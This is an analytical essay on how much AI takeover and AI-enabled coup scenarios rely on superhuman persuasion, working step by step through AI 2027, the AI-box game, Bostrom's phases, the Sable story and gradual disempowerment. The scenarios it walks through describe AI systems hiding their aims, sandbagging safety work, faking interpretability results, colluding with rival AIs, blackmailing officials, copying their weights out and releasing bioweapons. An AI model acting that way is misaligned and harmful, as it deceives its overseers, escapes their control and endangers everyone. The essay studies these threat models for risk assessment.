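# How much AI takeover and power-concentration scenarios depend on superhuman persuasion

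## The dispute over human limits in persuasion and forecasting

The persuasion ceiling is the claim that the best trained humans are already nearly as persuasive as any agent could be. The forecasting ceiling is the same claim about predicting events. Both come up in debates about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the scenarios include a step at which an AI system persuades someone or predicts what a rival will do. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to gain illegitimate control of a state or of the world. Scenarios of both kinds feature AI systems that win over the engineers who guard them, sway voters, or advise a plotter on when to strike. If humans are already near the limit, an AI system could do these things about as well as a gifted adviser or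 con artist, and societies have long experience with such people. That experience would be a poor guide to AI systems if the limit is much higher.

Nobody has measured where the limits of human persuasion and forecasting lie. The dispute took its present form in a 2025 exchange between two computer scientists who expect AI to change society over decades and a group of forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself far beyond human ability within two to ten years.

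### The prediction

In April 2025 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform economies slowly while people remain in charge of them. Part of their case is a prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The prediction applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.

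Kapoor and Narayanan start from chess, where programs are now so strong that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to them. They attribute this to speed, since chess rewards long sequences of fast calculation, and they think few real-world tasks do. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. In many other areas, they argue, much of what remains is irreducible error, which they define as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon". Their two examples of areas where humans perform essentially at that limit are forecasting and persuasion.

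Irreducible error is easiest to see in forecasting. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster says *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Skill can reduce the squared term to zero, but it cannot reduce *q*(1 − *q*). If a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster still has an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and one who says 50% has 0.25. The forecaster at 60% is off by ten percentage points but could improve their expected score by only 0.01. The claim of a forecasting ceiling is that the best human teams already have roughly this little room to improve on geopolitical questions.

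The persuasion half depends heavily on the condition about self-interest. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that people often underrate this condition, and cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included tests of how well language models persuade. Some of those tests only asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking to the model. Others carried a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do unprompted. Success on such tests is weak evidence that a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

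They also admit that the prediction is not fully precise. Humans have well-known minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration (events they call 70% likely happen more or less often than that) and limited patience in argument, and it is unclear how much of an AI's lead to attribute to these.

The prediction matters to their wider view of safety. They want people to control AI through auditing, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs, and they think this will be much more tractable if superhuman persuasion "turns out to be an unfounded concern". Auditing, for example, would do little good if the system could persuade the auditor to drop the findings.

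### The reply and the rejoinder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group accepts that some error is irreducible and disputes only how low error can go. It sees no reason to think the limit is at the human level, and doubts that there is a single human level. The most talented person in a village of a hundred is less able than the best in a city of a million, who is less able than the best in the world. Better tools and methods then raise the record further. In forecasting, Philip Tetlock began formal study of the subject around 1985 and identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting website Metaculus developed better ways of weighting a crowd's predictions. The group suggests that a sceptic in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit, and that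 one in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters.

They also argue that humans acquired their abilities on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate probabilistic forecasts, so it would be a coincidence if natural selection had brought those abilities exactly to the maximum possible. On persuasion, they reason by analogy that someone who had only ever seen a native village could not have predicted Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs.

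In its reply, AI Futures Project concedes that its opponents "have chosen their example well", and that forecasting is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than, say, energy generation. It adds in a footnote that humans might already have reached the maximum, since people understand the limits to forecasting so poorly that those limits could be anywhere. It objects that the other side has given little evidence either way.

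The broken records are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that earlier guesses about the limit were too low, but records would also keep falling as people approached a limit, by less each time, as a reader pointed out in a comment beneath the AI Futures Project's reply. Runners, for example, keep getting faster by smaller and smaller margins. Reagan and Jobs are doubtful examples too, since both mostly won over large audiences to things those audiences could happily want.

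Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that the evolutionary argument does not apply to their view, because they do not think biology fixes human ability. They think people are powerful because of their tools, including AI. They also think irreducible error can change, since better polling lowers it, and so does training that makes use of the extra data. But they deny that forecasting resembles chess. They argue that the computation in a forecast is fairly simple, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

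This makes the claim clearer and narrower. If the floor depends on data, then *q* in the formula above is a probability relative to what a forecaster could know, and a forecaster who knows more faces a lower floor. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) criticises the classic split of prediction error into reducible and irreducible parts for related reasons. Because the forecasting ceiling only limits what anyone can do with given data, an AI system with stolen messages, or with access to what millions of people type into a chatbot, could out-predict the best human team without better judgement.

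The claim is also inconsistent about what tools the humans may use. The original prediction refers to simple automated tools, while the September 2025 post allows that advances in AI will raise human performance too. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that if the comparison is with a human using AI, any improvement in AI also helps the human, which makes the claim true more or less by construction. The difference matters in a takeover scenario, because the engineer an AI system is trying to persuade may have no AI help. The same critique disputes the idea that machines pull far ahead only where speed counts. In predicting protein structures, human methods levelled off at around 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, though speed was not the obstacle. This is a fair objection, but it tells us less about elections, since a protein has a definite structure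 to find and an election result may depend on chance.

The critique holds that evidence is already falsifying both halves of the prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) puts top humans and AI systems in a "statistical dead heat" at forecasting.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI Futures reply, made the fullest attempt to work out how much forecasting can still improve in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in August 2026. He starts with the case for a limit, which he credits to Daniel Reeves. A 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on sports results and box-office takings, and the markets cut the error by only 3% to 6%. The remaining error may be pure chance. Alexander objects that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to make sport unpredictable. Reeves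 and his colleagues had tested for this by looking only at lopsided American football games, where the best market's typical error was still 13.0 points, against 13.5 for a model that used little beyond the teams' win-loss records. Alexander is unconvinced, because professional forecasters beat blind guessing by 0.13 Brier points on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, against 0.04 for the markets in the sports data, which suggests that knowledge improves forecasts more in politics than in sport.

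He gives odds of about 70–30 that AI forecasters will far surpass top humans, and then estimates how far ahead they could get. His scale puts the average human at 0, professional superforecasters at 35, the elite team Samotsvety at 40 to 50 and a perfect record at 100. He bases each estimate on the size of a past advance. The last column gives the probability that the best possible AI would assign, on average, to an event that does happen when a prediction market had put it at 50%.

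| If the best possible AI beats the best humans by as much as… | Its score | Its forecast where the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets beat simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety beat ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs beat human champions | 85 | 62% |

The gain is 4 to 12 percentage points. Alexander calls some of this napkin arithmetic, done partly with AI help, and the analogies are his choices, not measurements. The gain also varies by question. Chance might play very little part in whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, so a good enough forecaster could nearly know the answer. Still, Alexander expects AI to exceed human limits, and even his figures describe an adviser that is worth listening to but will often be wrong about who wins.

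The September 2025 post defends its claim about forecasting but gives no separate argument for its claim about persuasion, and the AI Futures reply has only three sentences on persuasion. This gap matters because takeover scenarios rely on persuasion more often than on forecasting. It is also unclear what irreducible error means for persuasion, since a persuader tries to change the outcome, not just predict it. The nearest equivalent would be the share of people whom nobody could persuade, whatever they said, and no one in this exchange has tried to estimate it.

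### What the prediction leaves open

Someone could accept the prediction and still expect AI to be dangerous, because it covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. It leaves out offering an investor a real profit or an official a better job. Plotters have long recruited people this way, and an AI system with money could do the same.

Deception is a borderline case. Skilled fraudsters regularly get people to act against their own interests while believing the opposite. The natural reading of the prediction is that AI could deceive people as well as these fraudsters do, but will not do much better.

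The prediction also concerns how well an agent performs a task, not how many times it can perform it. An AI system that is no more persuasive than a trained canvasser but can hold a million conversations at once is consistent with it. The forecasting claim covers geopolitical events, not when a particular security team will be short of staff.

Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about human limits covers only persuasion and forecasting. They expect AI capabilities in general to keep increasing indefinitely. The prediction does not cover hacking, programming or weapons design, and their essay excludes military AI. Their confidence that people can stay in control rests mainly on other claims, about slow adoption and about defences outside the AI system. AI Futures Project argues that even if AI never surpassed the brightest humans, people would face minds of that quality running many times faster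 and in as many copies as anyone wanted to make. The two camps later worked on a joint statement of what they agree about, but they disagree more about that prospect than about how accurately AI can forecast.

### Three grades of skill and the removal test

The word "superhuman" covers everything from a narrow win in an experiment to something like mind control, and much of the argument about scenarios turns on which of these a writer has in mind. Three grades keep them apart:

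- Top-human: as good as the best human specialists, but not better. For persuasion, think of an excellent negotiator, recruiter of spies or confidence trickster.
- Modestly superhuman: reliably better than the best human specialists at the same task, by a margin that experiments can measure.
- Far-superhuman: able to do what no human specialist could, such as turning a determined opponent or making a hopeless candidate the favourite.

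Each grade applies to a single skill, so one system can be top-human at persuasion and far-superhuman at chess. Kapoor and Narayanan predict roughly top-human performance in persuasion and forecasting. The arguments in the AI Futures reply, if they are right, show that AI could do better than that, but not that it could do much better. Alexander's estimates for forecasting fall within the modestly superhuman grade. A fast takeoff, meaning a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years, would bring AI to the limit sooner but would not determine how high the limit is.

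A scenario can also use a skill in different ways:

- The skill is necessary when the step fails without it and nothing else the AI has would do the job.
- It speeds things up when the step would succeed anyway, but later or at greater cost.
- It can be replaced when another means, such as hacking, force or money, would achieve the same result.
- It is not used when the step never called on it, whatever the tone of the story suggests.

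The removal test sorts the steps of a scenario into these kinds. It assumes that the AI persuades and forecasts only as well as the best humans, and leaves its other abilities as the scenario has them. For each step, the analyst asks whether it would still work and what would replace the superhuman persuasion or forecasting. The substitute has to be specific, so "it would find a way" does not count.

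In an invented case, an AI system that runs a shipping company's software develops aims of its own and tries to escape the company's control. It persuades an engineer to give it a password. It predicts the week when a strike will distract the security staff, and copies itself to outside servers then. It pays for the servers by doing freelance programming under false names. The directors find out what it has done and order a shutdown, but the system talks them into cancelling the order.

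Most of the plot would still work if the system were only as skilled as the best humans. It would fail to trick many engineers, but it needs to trick only one, and if it is good at hacking it may not need a password at all. Foreseeing the strike only saves time, since the system could instead read the staff rota or wait for a public holiday. Paying for the servers requires neither persuasion nor forecasting. Only the scene with the directors requires superhuman skill. They are forewarned and hostile, and refusing is plainly in their own interest, so changing their minds would take far-superhuman persuasion. As the story stands, the system needs that persuasion to keep running at the company. But the copies on the outside servers do not depend on the directors' decision, so if escape was the aim, the plot had succeeded before anyone called the meeting.

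## AI takeover scenarios, step by step

In the invented shipping company case, superhuman persuasion was essential only in the scene where the AI system could do nothing except communicate. The earliest published takeover stories put the AI in that position from the start.

### The AI that could only talk

In the early 2000s, people who worried about advanced AI often pictured it as a program on an isolated computer, connected to the world only by a text terminal. For safety, its keepers would ask questions, read the answers and never let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that a much more intelligent system would persuade its keeper to release it, and in 2002 he began testing the idea with a game. One player played the AI and the other played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and the AI player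 could not offer the gatekeeper any real-world reward. Yudkowsky played the AI five times against people who had said that nothing could make them let the AI out. He won the first three games, lost the next two, and never published the transcripts.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in a note to *AI 2027*, find it amazing that any gatekeeper loses, since the gatekeeper only has to keep refusing. They also point to later games between other players, in which each side won some. These games are poor evidence about real guards, because there were few of them, the gatekeepers were volunteers, and outsiders cannot check what the players wrote. If the wins are genuine, an AI needs only human skill to get past some gatekeepers, since the persuaders were human. But if the gatekeepers were half playing along, we can't learn anything from the wins about guards with a real reason to refuse.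 Either way, the games don't show that escape takes superhuman persuasion.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a confined AI could take over in four phases. Programmers first build a system that depends on them. The system then becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself. In the third phase, it hides its aims and gathers resources. In the last, it no longer needs secrecy and strikes openly. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that such a system might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would let a confined AI persuade its gatekeepers, recruit human supporters and push governments towards a course of action.

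Even in this scenario, the AI could complete most steps without persuasion. With what Bostrom calls the hacking superpower, it could break out of its confinement and then get money and computers. The open strike relies on weapons. The AI needs persuasion only if its confinement could stop a superhuman hacker and its keepers still talk to it.

An escaped AI without a body also needs people to do physical work for it. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* describes an AI that designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then finds one person online to pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive. Criminals recruit helpers in all three ways. The AI can approach as many people as it likes and needs only one to agree, so the persuasive skill of the best humans is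 enough, and it may not need even that if it can pay.

Companies no longer keep their AI systems in a box. They sell systems that browse the web, write and run programs, and act through their users' accounts, so such a system does not need to persuade anyone to let it reach the outside world. It is still partly confined, because leaving the data centre would mean copying out its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. In *AI 2027*, one model's weights take up about ten terabytes, and the company closes so many of its fast outside connections that a thief would need more than three months to copy the weights out.

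Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that an AI with hostile aims would choose to escape, because its keepers would eventually notice, while a system that stays and appears loyal receives more and more responsibility. They admit they could be wrong, partly because escaped copies could act quickly without human approval. If they are right, the AI needs people to keep doing what they already do, whereas the AI in the older AI-box scenario had to persuade someone to break a rule. However, TakeOverBench still treats takeover through communication, social engineering and long-range planning as a separate scenario, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*.

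### AI 2027: inside the company

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. It is among the most detailed takeover stories in print. In its "race" ending, AI systems kill almost everyone. In its "slowdown" ending, humans keep control, though a small committee ends up with most of the power. When they published it, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later.

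*AI 2027* describes its main AI, Agent-5, as much better than the best humans at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma. For forecasting, Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that readers imagine something moderately beyond the best superforecasters. The scenario therefore assumes at least modestly superhuman skill at politics and forecasting, and probably more at politics.

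The first half takes place inside OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and is driven by automated research. By March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. A reader may well doubt these speeds, but they depend on how good AI is at research, not on how persuasive it is. OpenBrain's executives already plan to automate their laboratory, so nobody has to persuade them to do it.

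Training leaves Agent-4 with goals its developers did not intend. It wants to keep doing research, gain resources and avoid losing power, and it tries to hide this but does not do it very well. The weaker Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, which suggests Agent-4 had been holding back. Probes of its internal workings also detect thoughts about deception and takeover where they don't belong. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, but the takeover goes ahead even though the deception has failed.

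Agent-4 is next given the job of designing its successor, Agent-5, which it builds with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. It does most of this work openly, because research on making a new model loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research on making it follow the company's rules. It hides the rest by obscuring its results and perhaps by hacking. When people ask what it is doing, it claims that the research is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. OpenBrain has about ten specialists who could check the work, plus copies of Agent-3 whose judgement they cannot fully trust. The alignment team, which works on making the models follow human intentions, sends urgent memos that management ignores.

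A dishonest contractor could run the same bluff if nobody else understood the machinery. The step depends on how much work Agent-4 produces, how hard that work is to follow, and how few people read it. The slowdown ending supports this, because there OpenBrain decides to investigate the same Agent-4. It locks the shared memory the copies use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies about their work. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts the model down. A story can't prove how a real company would fare, but it does show what its writers think the outcome depends on, and here Agent-4's persuasive skill does not save it from a determined investigation.

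### The decision to race

The two endings diverge at a vote. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

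*AI 2027* involves no AI persuasion at this step. Agent-4 takes no part in the debate, humans make the case for racing, and the people who decide stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. But a small amount of AI persuasion would matter here, since the result would reverse if two members changed their minds. Good human lobbyists win over two undecided people out of ten often enough that an AI would not need to be more persuasive than they are to tip such a vote.

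Once the vote is won, Agent-5 has to keep the committee's trust. It reads the company's email and internal messages, works out which evidence would make the committee call a halt, and makes sure it never appears. This is the closest the story comes to needing superhuman forecasting, but a human adviser who could read the same correspondence would also predict such a small group well. Agent-5 also builds a tool for reading the model's thoughts, which is accurate in every test and then falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that persuading the committee is not difficult, because it decided months earlier that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since.

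China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

By December 2027 cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours every day through a charismatic video avatar. It slants its advice and arranges favours between politicians. It may blackmail a stubborn official when it is sure it won't be caught. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, and that the story would make sense even if it were only as good at them as a typical corporate lobbyist. They say they are not claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything.

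That is a lower standard than top-human, and it seems about right for the officials. Agent-5 gives them the best advice available, faster than anyone else. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. This is economic leverage, meaning influence that comes from providing something others depend on, and Agent-5 would have it even without charm.

The claim is much less convincing for the public. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The October leak causes a massive backlash, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. By the middle of 2028, people who are losing their jobs are happy to be replaced, because Agent-5 manages the transition so skilfully and the government pays them so generously. A typical lobbyist could not change opinion that much in a year. The payments could explain some of the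 change, since tax revenue in the story rises as fast as the economy.

The United States also elects a president in November 2028, but the race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't describe the campaign. A candidate could run against AI with the support of everyone who distrusted it a year earlier. If Agent-5 is only as good as the best human campaigners, the takeover requires either that both main candidates already depend on it or that voters care more about their payments than their suspicions. Either could happen, but removing superhuman persuasion weakens the scenario more here than at any other step, and *AI 2027* offers only prosperity as a substitute.

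### Robots, a treaty and the attack

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and promises them better ones within months. The commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Because each AI urges its own side to arm against the other, the warnings soon come true, which makes them easy to believe. Agent-5 also outperforms the human strategists in every war game, so the generals have a reason to trust it besides its persuasiveness.

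Both governments then create special economic zones, where they waive ordinary regulations and AI plans factory construction. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers come for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. Alexander says this requires money, government support and factories. He expects investors to agree at once, and he thinks an AI company could buy whatever factories it needs, since in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car makers except Tesla combined. He expects the government to agree because a country that automated half-heartedly would fall behind one that automated fully, and he adds that politics is a skill like any other and superintelligences will be good at it. Of the three requirements, only government support depends much on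 persuasion, and Alexander's point about rivalry already offers governments a reason to agree.

The treaty of 2029 is a harder case. DeepCent's AI has misaligned aims of its own, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and secretly bargains with it against the humans. The two AIs then propose ending the arms race by replacing both countries' AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1. It is supposedly built to want both nations to flourish, but it actually serves the two AIs. The leaders need little persuading, because the treaty gives them peace. But the plan also requires specialists in both countries, who are looking for the other side's tricks, to miss the flaw in the design. They miss it because the AIs designed Consensus-1 and no human can understand the design. The plan therefore requires far-superhuman engineering, but only the persuasive skill of a competent diplomat.

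If the bargain failed, two hostile AIs with an army each might fight, or one might expose the other to the humans. The risk of exposure is a weak point in any takeover that needs several AI systems to collude. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) sets its story among three American companies only a month apart in AI development, which raises the number of systems that could inform on each other. The close race also puts each company under more pressure to cut corners.

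By early 2030 the robot economy has run out of room, and Consensus-1 asks to expand into areas where people live. It gets permission easily because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has a hold over government and media. A few months later it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors, and no part of the attack requires persuading anyone.

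The attack does not require much forecasting either. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 judges that it could plausibly stage an open coup, though humans might still shut it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that it cares far more about reliability than speed, so it waits. Its successor attacks two and a half years later, when everyone knows that humans would lose. An agent that can wait until a fight is one-sided does not need to predict the result of a close one. But waiting is risky, since every month gives someone another chance to discover the plan.

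*My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the bioweapon's success is "far from the slam-dunk" of the story, because a world able to build such weapons would also give defenders powers far beyond today's. This is a fair objection to the last step, but better technology does not protect people who have handed their laboratories, hospitals and sensors to Consensus-1. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much people trusted the AI in the years before.

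### Persuasion and pace

Alexander reports that the team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion and ended up weakly predicting that it is possible. He thinks it speeds things up because AIs can use it before they have robots, for example to build support for their plans. But he thinks the scenario is "overdetermined" enough that little changes if superhuman persuasion is impossible.

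He also argues against a persuasion ceiling. The charm of someone like Bill Clinton, like Usain Bolt's running, lies at the far end of a bell curve. If nature had set a limit just above the best humans, he argues, many people would be bunched up against it and nobody would stand out. This is a reasonable argument against a hard limit on a persuader's talent, but a weaker one against a limit on results, because those also depend on the listeners. Someone with twice Clinton's charm might win only slightly more votes than Clinton, because most of the remaining voters have made up their minds.

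The AI Futures Project relies more on persuasion when it argues with Kapoor and Narayanan about how fast AI will spread. The group writes that once AI companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, "like influencing bureaucracies to cut ...". This is compatible with Alexander's view, since cutting red tape is a matter of speed. But speed is the main point on which the group disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan. Someone who accepts the persuasion ceiling can therefore reject part of the group's argument about speed, even if they cannot show that the takeover would fail.

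It is hard to say how much time superhuman persuasion saves. Alexander uses Willow Run for comparison, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money, official support, and existing plants and staff. *AI 2027* supposes that superintelligence could manage such a conversion in one year, though Alexander is sceptical. Better engineering and management would account for some of the two years saved. Without wartime support, permits and local opposition could make the delay much longer.

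The AI Futures Project offers evidence that people adopt AI without any persuasion. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also mentions $800 million in contracts that the Defense Department signed with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. The group thinks the keenest adopters will set the pace, and that only AI companies, the government and the military matter for its scenario. The government and the military are already keen, and AI companies don't need anyone's permission. But these figures measure use, and a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still decides on the treatment. The scenario needs officials to give up decisions, including decisions about weapons, and adoption surveys can't show that they would.

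Speed also affects how many people have to go along. If AI improves as fast as in *AI 2027*, Alexander expects there to be no time for a mass campaign or legislation, and the outcome depends on a small number of people inside the companies. A persuader would then have few people to win over. A slower build-up brings in voters, courts, local governments, foreign allies and rival AI companies, any of whom may object. So a limit on AI's persuasive ability might delay a takeover and thereby expose it to more opponents. Whether those opponents would succeed depends on how useful AI has become to them by then and how close the nearest rival is.

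### A system that escapes

Yudkowsky's more recent scenario no longer centers on a gatekeeper. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell the story of Sable, a model trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable develops its own aims during a long run on hard mathematical problems and hides them from its makers. It copies itself onto outside computers, then acquires money and employs or deceives people who do not know who they are working for. With their help it makes a virus that gives many of its victims cancer. People turn to AI to find treatments and give it ever more computing power and authority. Sable uses these to become vastly more intelligent, and humanity does not survive.

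Sable escapes by hacking. Its recruiting resembles what the vials required in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, and the same substitutes for persuasion apply. In the middle of the story, Sable creates a need that only AI can meet, so it does not have to argue for more power. People who hand over computers to save their families are acting in their own interest, so this part of the story is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction.

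Forecasting is more of a problem for Sable than for Agent-5. Sable needs the disease to be bad enough that governments turn to AI, but mild enough that they can still run power stations and chip factories. Top human forecasters would have little idea how a society would respond to something so new. A careful attacker could reduce the risk by preparing treatments in advance and releasing them when needed, but not eliminate it. If the forecasting ceiling is real, Sable might well cause a catastrophe without gaining control.

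Yudkowsky and Soares use the Sable story only as an illustration and say they cannot predict the actual route to takeover. They compare this to chess, where someone playing the best program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The removal test cannot settle this claim, because the claim includes no specific step to remove. A ceiling on persuasion and forecasting would limit two of the AI's possible routes, but it would leave technology and hacking, where Yudkowsky and Soares expect the largest gap.

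### Losing influence without a plot

All of these scenarios require people to hand work over to machines. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this handover alone could be enough to disempower people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people leverage beyond their votes, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions can keep running while needing people less, and they face less pressure to look after them.

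This can happen without any AI seeking power. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that automates, and a state that keeps slow human officials may fall behind its neighbours. The spheres also affect one another, because those who profit from automation can spend the money on politics and the media, and so weaken the rules that might have slowed them. States that live on oil revenue are a partial parallel, since they can listen less to citizens whose taxes they do not need.

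Removing superhuman persuasion hardly affects this argument, which requires AI to be cheap and good enough at ordinary work for competition to drive its adoption. Persuasion matters mainly in culture, where AI systems might write much of what people read and keep many of them company. The volume of this material, and how closely it fits each reader, could matter more than how persuasive any single message is.

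Superhuman forecasting might help people resist a takeover. Alexander imagines ordinary citizens with AI forecasters that all predict the same loss of power and agree on the best ways to prevent it, so civil society responds more effectively than it does with its usual scattered protests. If AI can't forecast much better than humans, these citizens would have only human-level warnings.

One objection is that if AI systems do what their owners ask, people who see their influence shrinking can ask for help in keeping it, and voters can tax the new wealth while they still have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each step towards dependence makes sense for whoever takes it, so nobody has a strong reason to be the first to stop. Who is right depends on whether laws can protect people who no longer have much bargaining power, and the evidence on that is mostly historical analogy.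 This loss of influence would be slow enough to leave more chances to correct it than a war with Agent-5 would.

The table applies the removal test to the main steps. The fourth column gives the lowest grade of persuasion or forecasting at which each step could still plausibly work.

| Scenario | Step | Skill the story assumes | Grade needed | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined AI | Getting past the gatekeeper | Superhuman persuasion | Top-human for a weak gatekeeper, far-superhuman for a determined one | Hacking, unless the confinement is sound |
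| Confined AI | Finding helpers outside | Social manipulation | Top-human | Money, blackmail, many attempts |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Automating research | AI research, copying (running many instances of one model) | None | Not needed |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Designing Agent-5 | Deceiving overseers | Top-human or less | Complexity, too few people checking |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Vote to keep racing | None by the AI | None | Human rivalry and ambition |
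| *AI 2027*, race ending | Keeping officials' trust | Superhuman politics and prediction | Top-human or less | Useful advice, access to email, faked tests |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Winning over a hostile public within a year | Superhuman politics | Possibly modestly superhuman | Payments and growth, probably more slowly |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Economic zones and robots | Engineering, management, some persuasion | Top-human | Arms race, investors' money |
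| *AI 2027*, race ending | Treaty with China's AI | Bargaining between AIs, deceiving inspectors | Top-human | A design no human can check |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Final attack | Biology, robotics | None | Waiting until the outcome is certain |
| Sable | Recruiting helpers | Deception | Top-human | Money, many attempts |
| Sable | Using a disease to gain power | Biology, forecasting how society reacts | Possibly modestly superhuman forecasting | Treatments prepared in advance, at greater risk |
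| Gradual disempowerment | Replacing people in institutions | Cheap, competent work | None | Not needed |

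## Scenarios in which people use AI to seize power

Gradual disempowerment would take away ordinary people's leverage without anyone planning it, but someone who wanted power could also cause the same loss on purpose. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

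The people trying to seize power in these scenarios already hold a good deal of it, and the AI does what they want. Their obstacle is the other people whose help they need.

### Why a usurper needs other people

The central idea of *AI-enabled coups* is that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. A general who orders troops to surround a parliament can't be sure that they will obey, or that nobody will warn the parliament first. A president who wants the tax office to ruin his opponents needs tax inspectors willing to do it. Both have to get people to cooperate through promises, threats or arguments, and some will refuse.

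AI could do the soldiers' and inspectors' jobs. It could also do much of the work in the economy, as Davidson says in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), so a ruler would have less to fear from a strike. Whoever controls how these systems are trained can train them to obey, so he doesn't need to persuade them. In terms of the removal test, the plotter no longer uses persuasion at the step where earlier plotters needed it most.

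Suppose, for illustration, that a plot depends on the silence of 100 people, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody talks is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If a superb persuader cut each person's chance of talking tenfold, to 0.1%, the plot would stay secret about 90% of the time. Replacing 90 of the people with machines would keep the plot equally secret without such a persuader, since 0.99 to the power of 10 is also about 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the exact figures would differ, but a smaller group still gives a plot fewer ways to leak.

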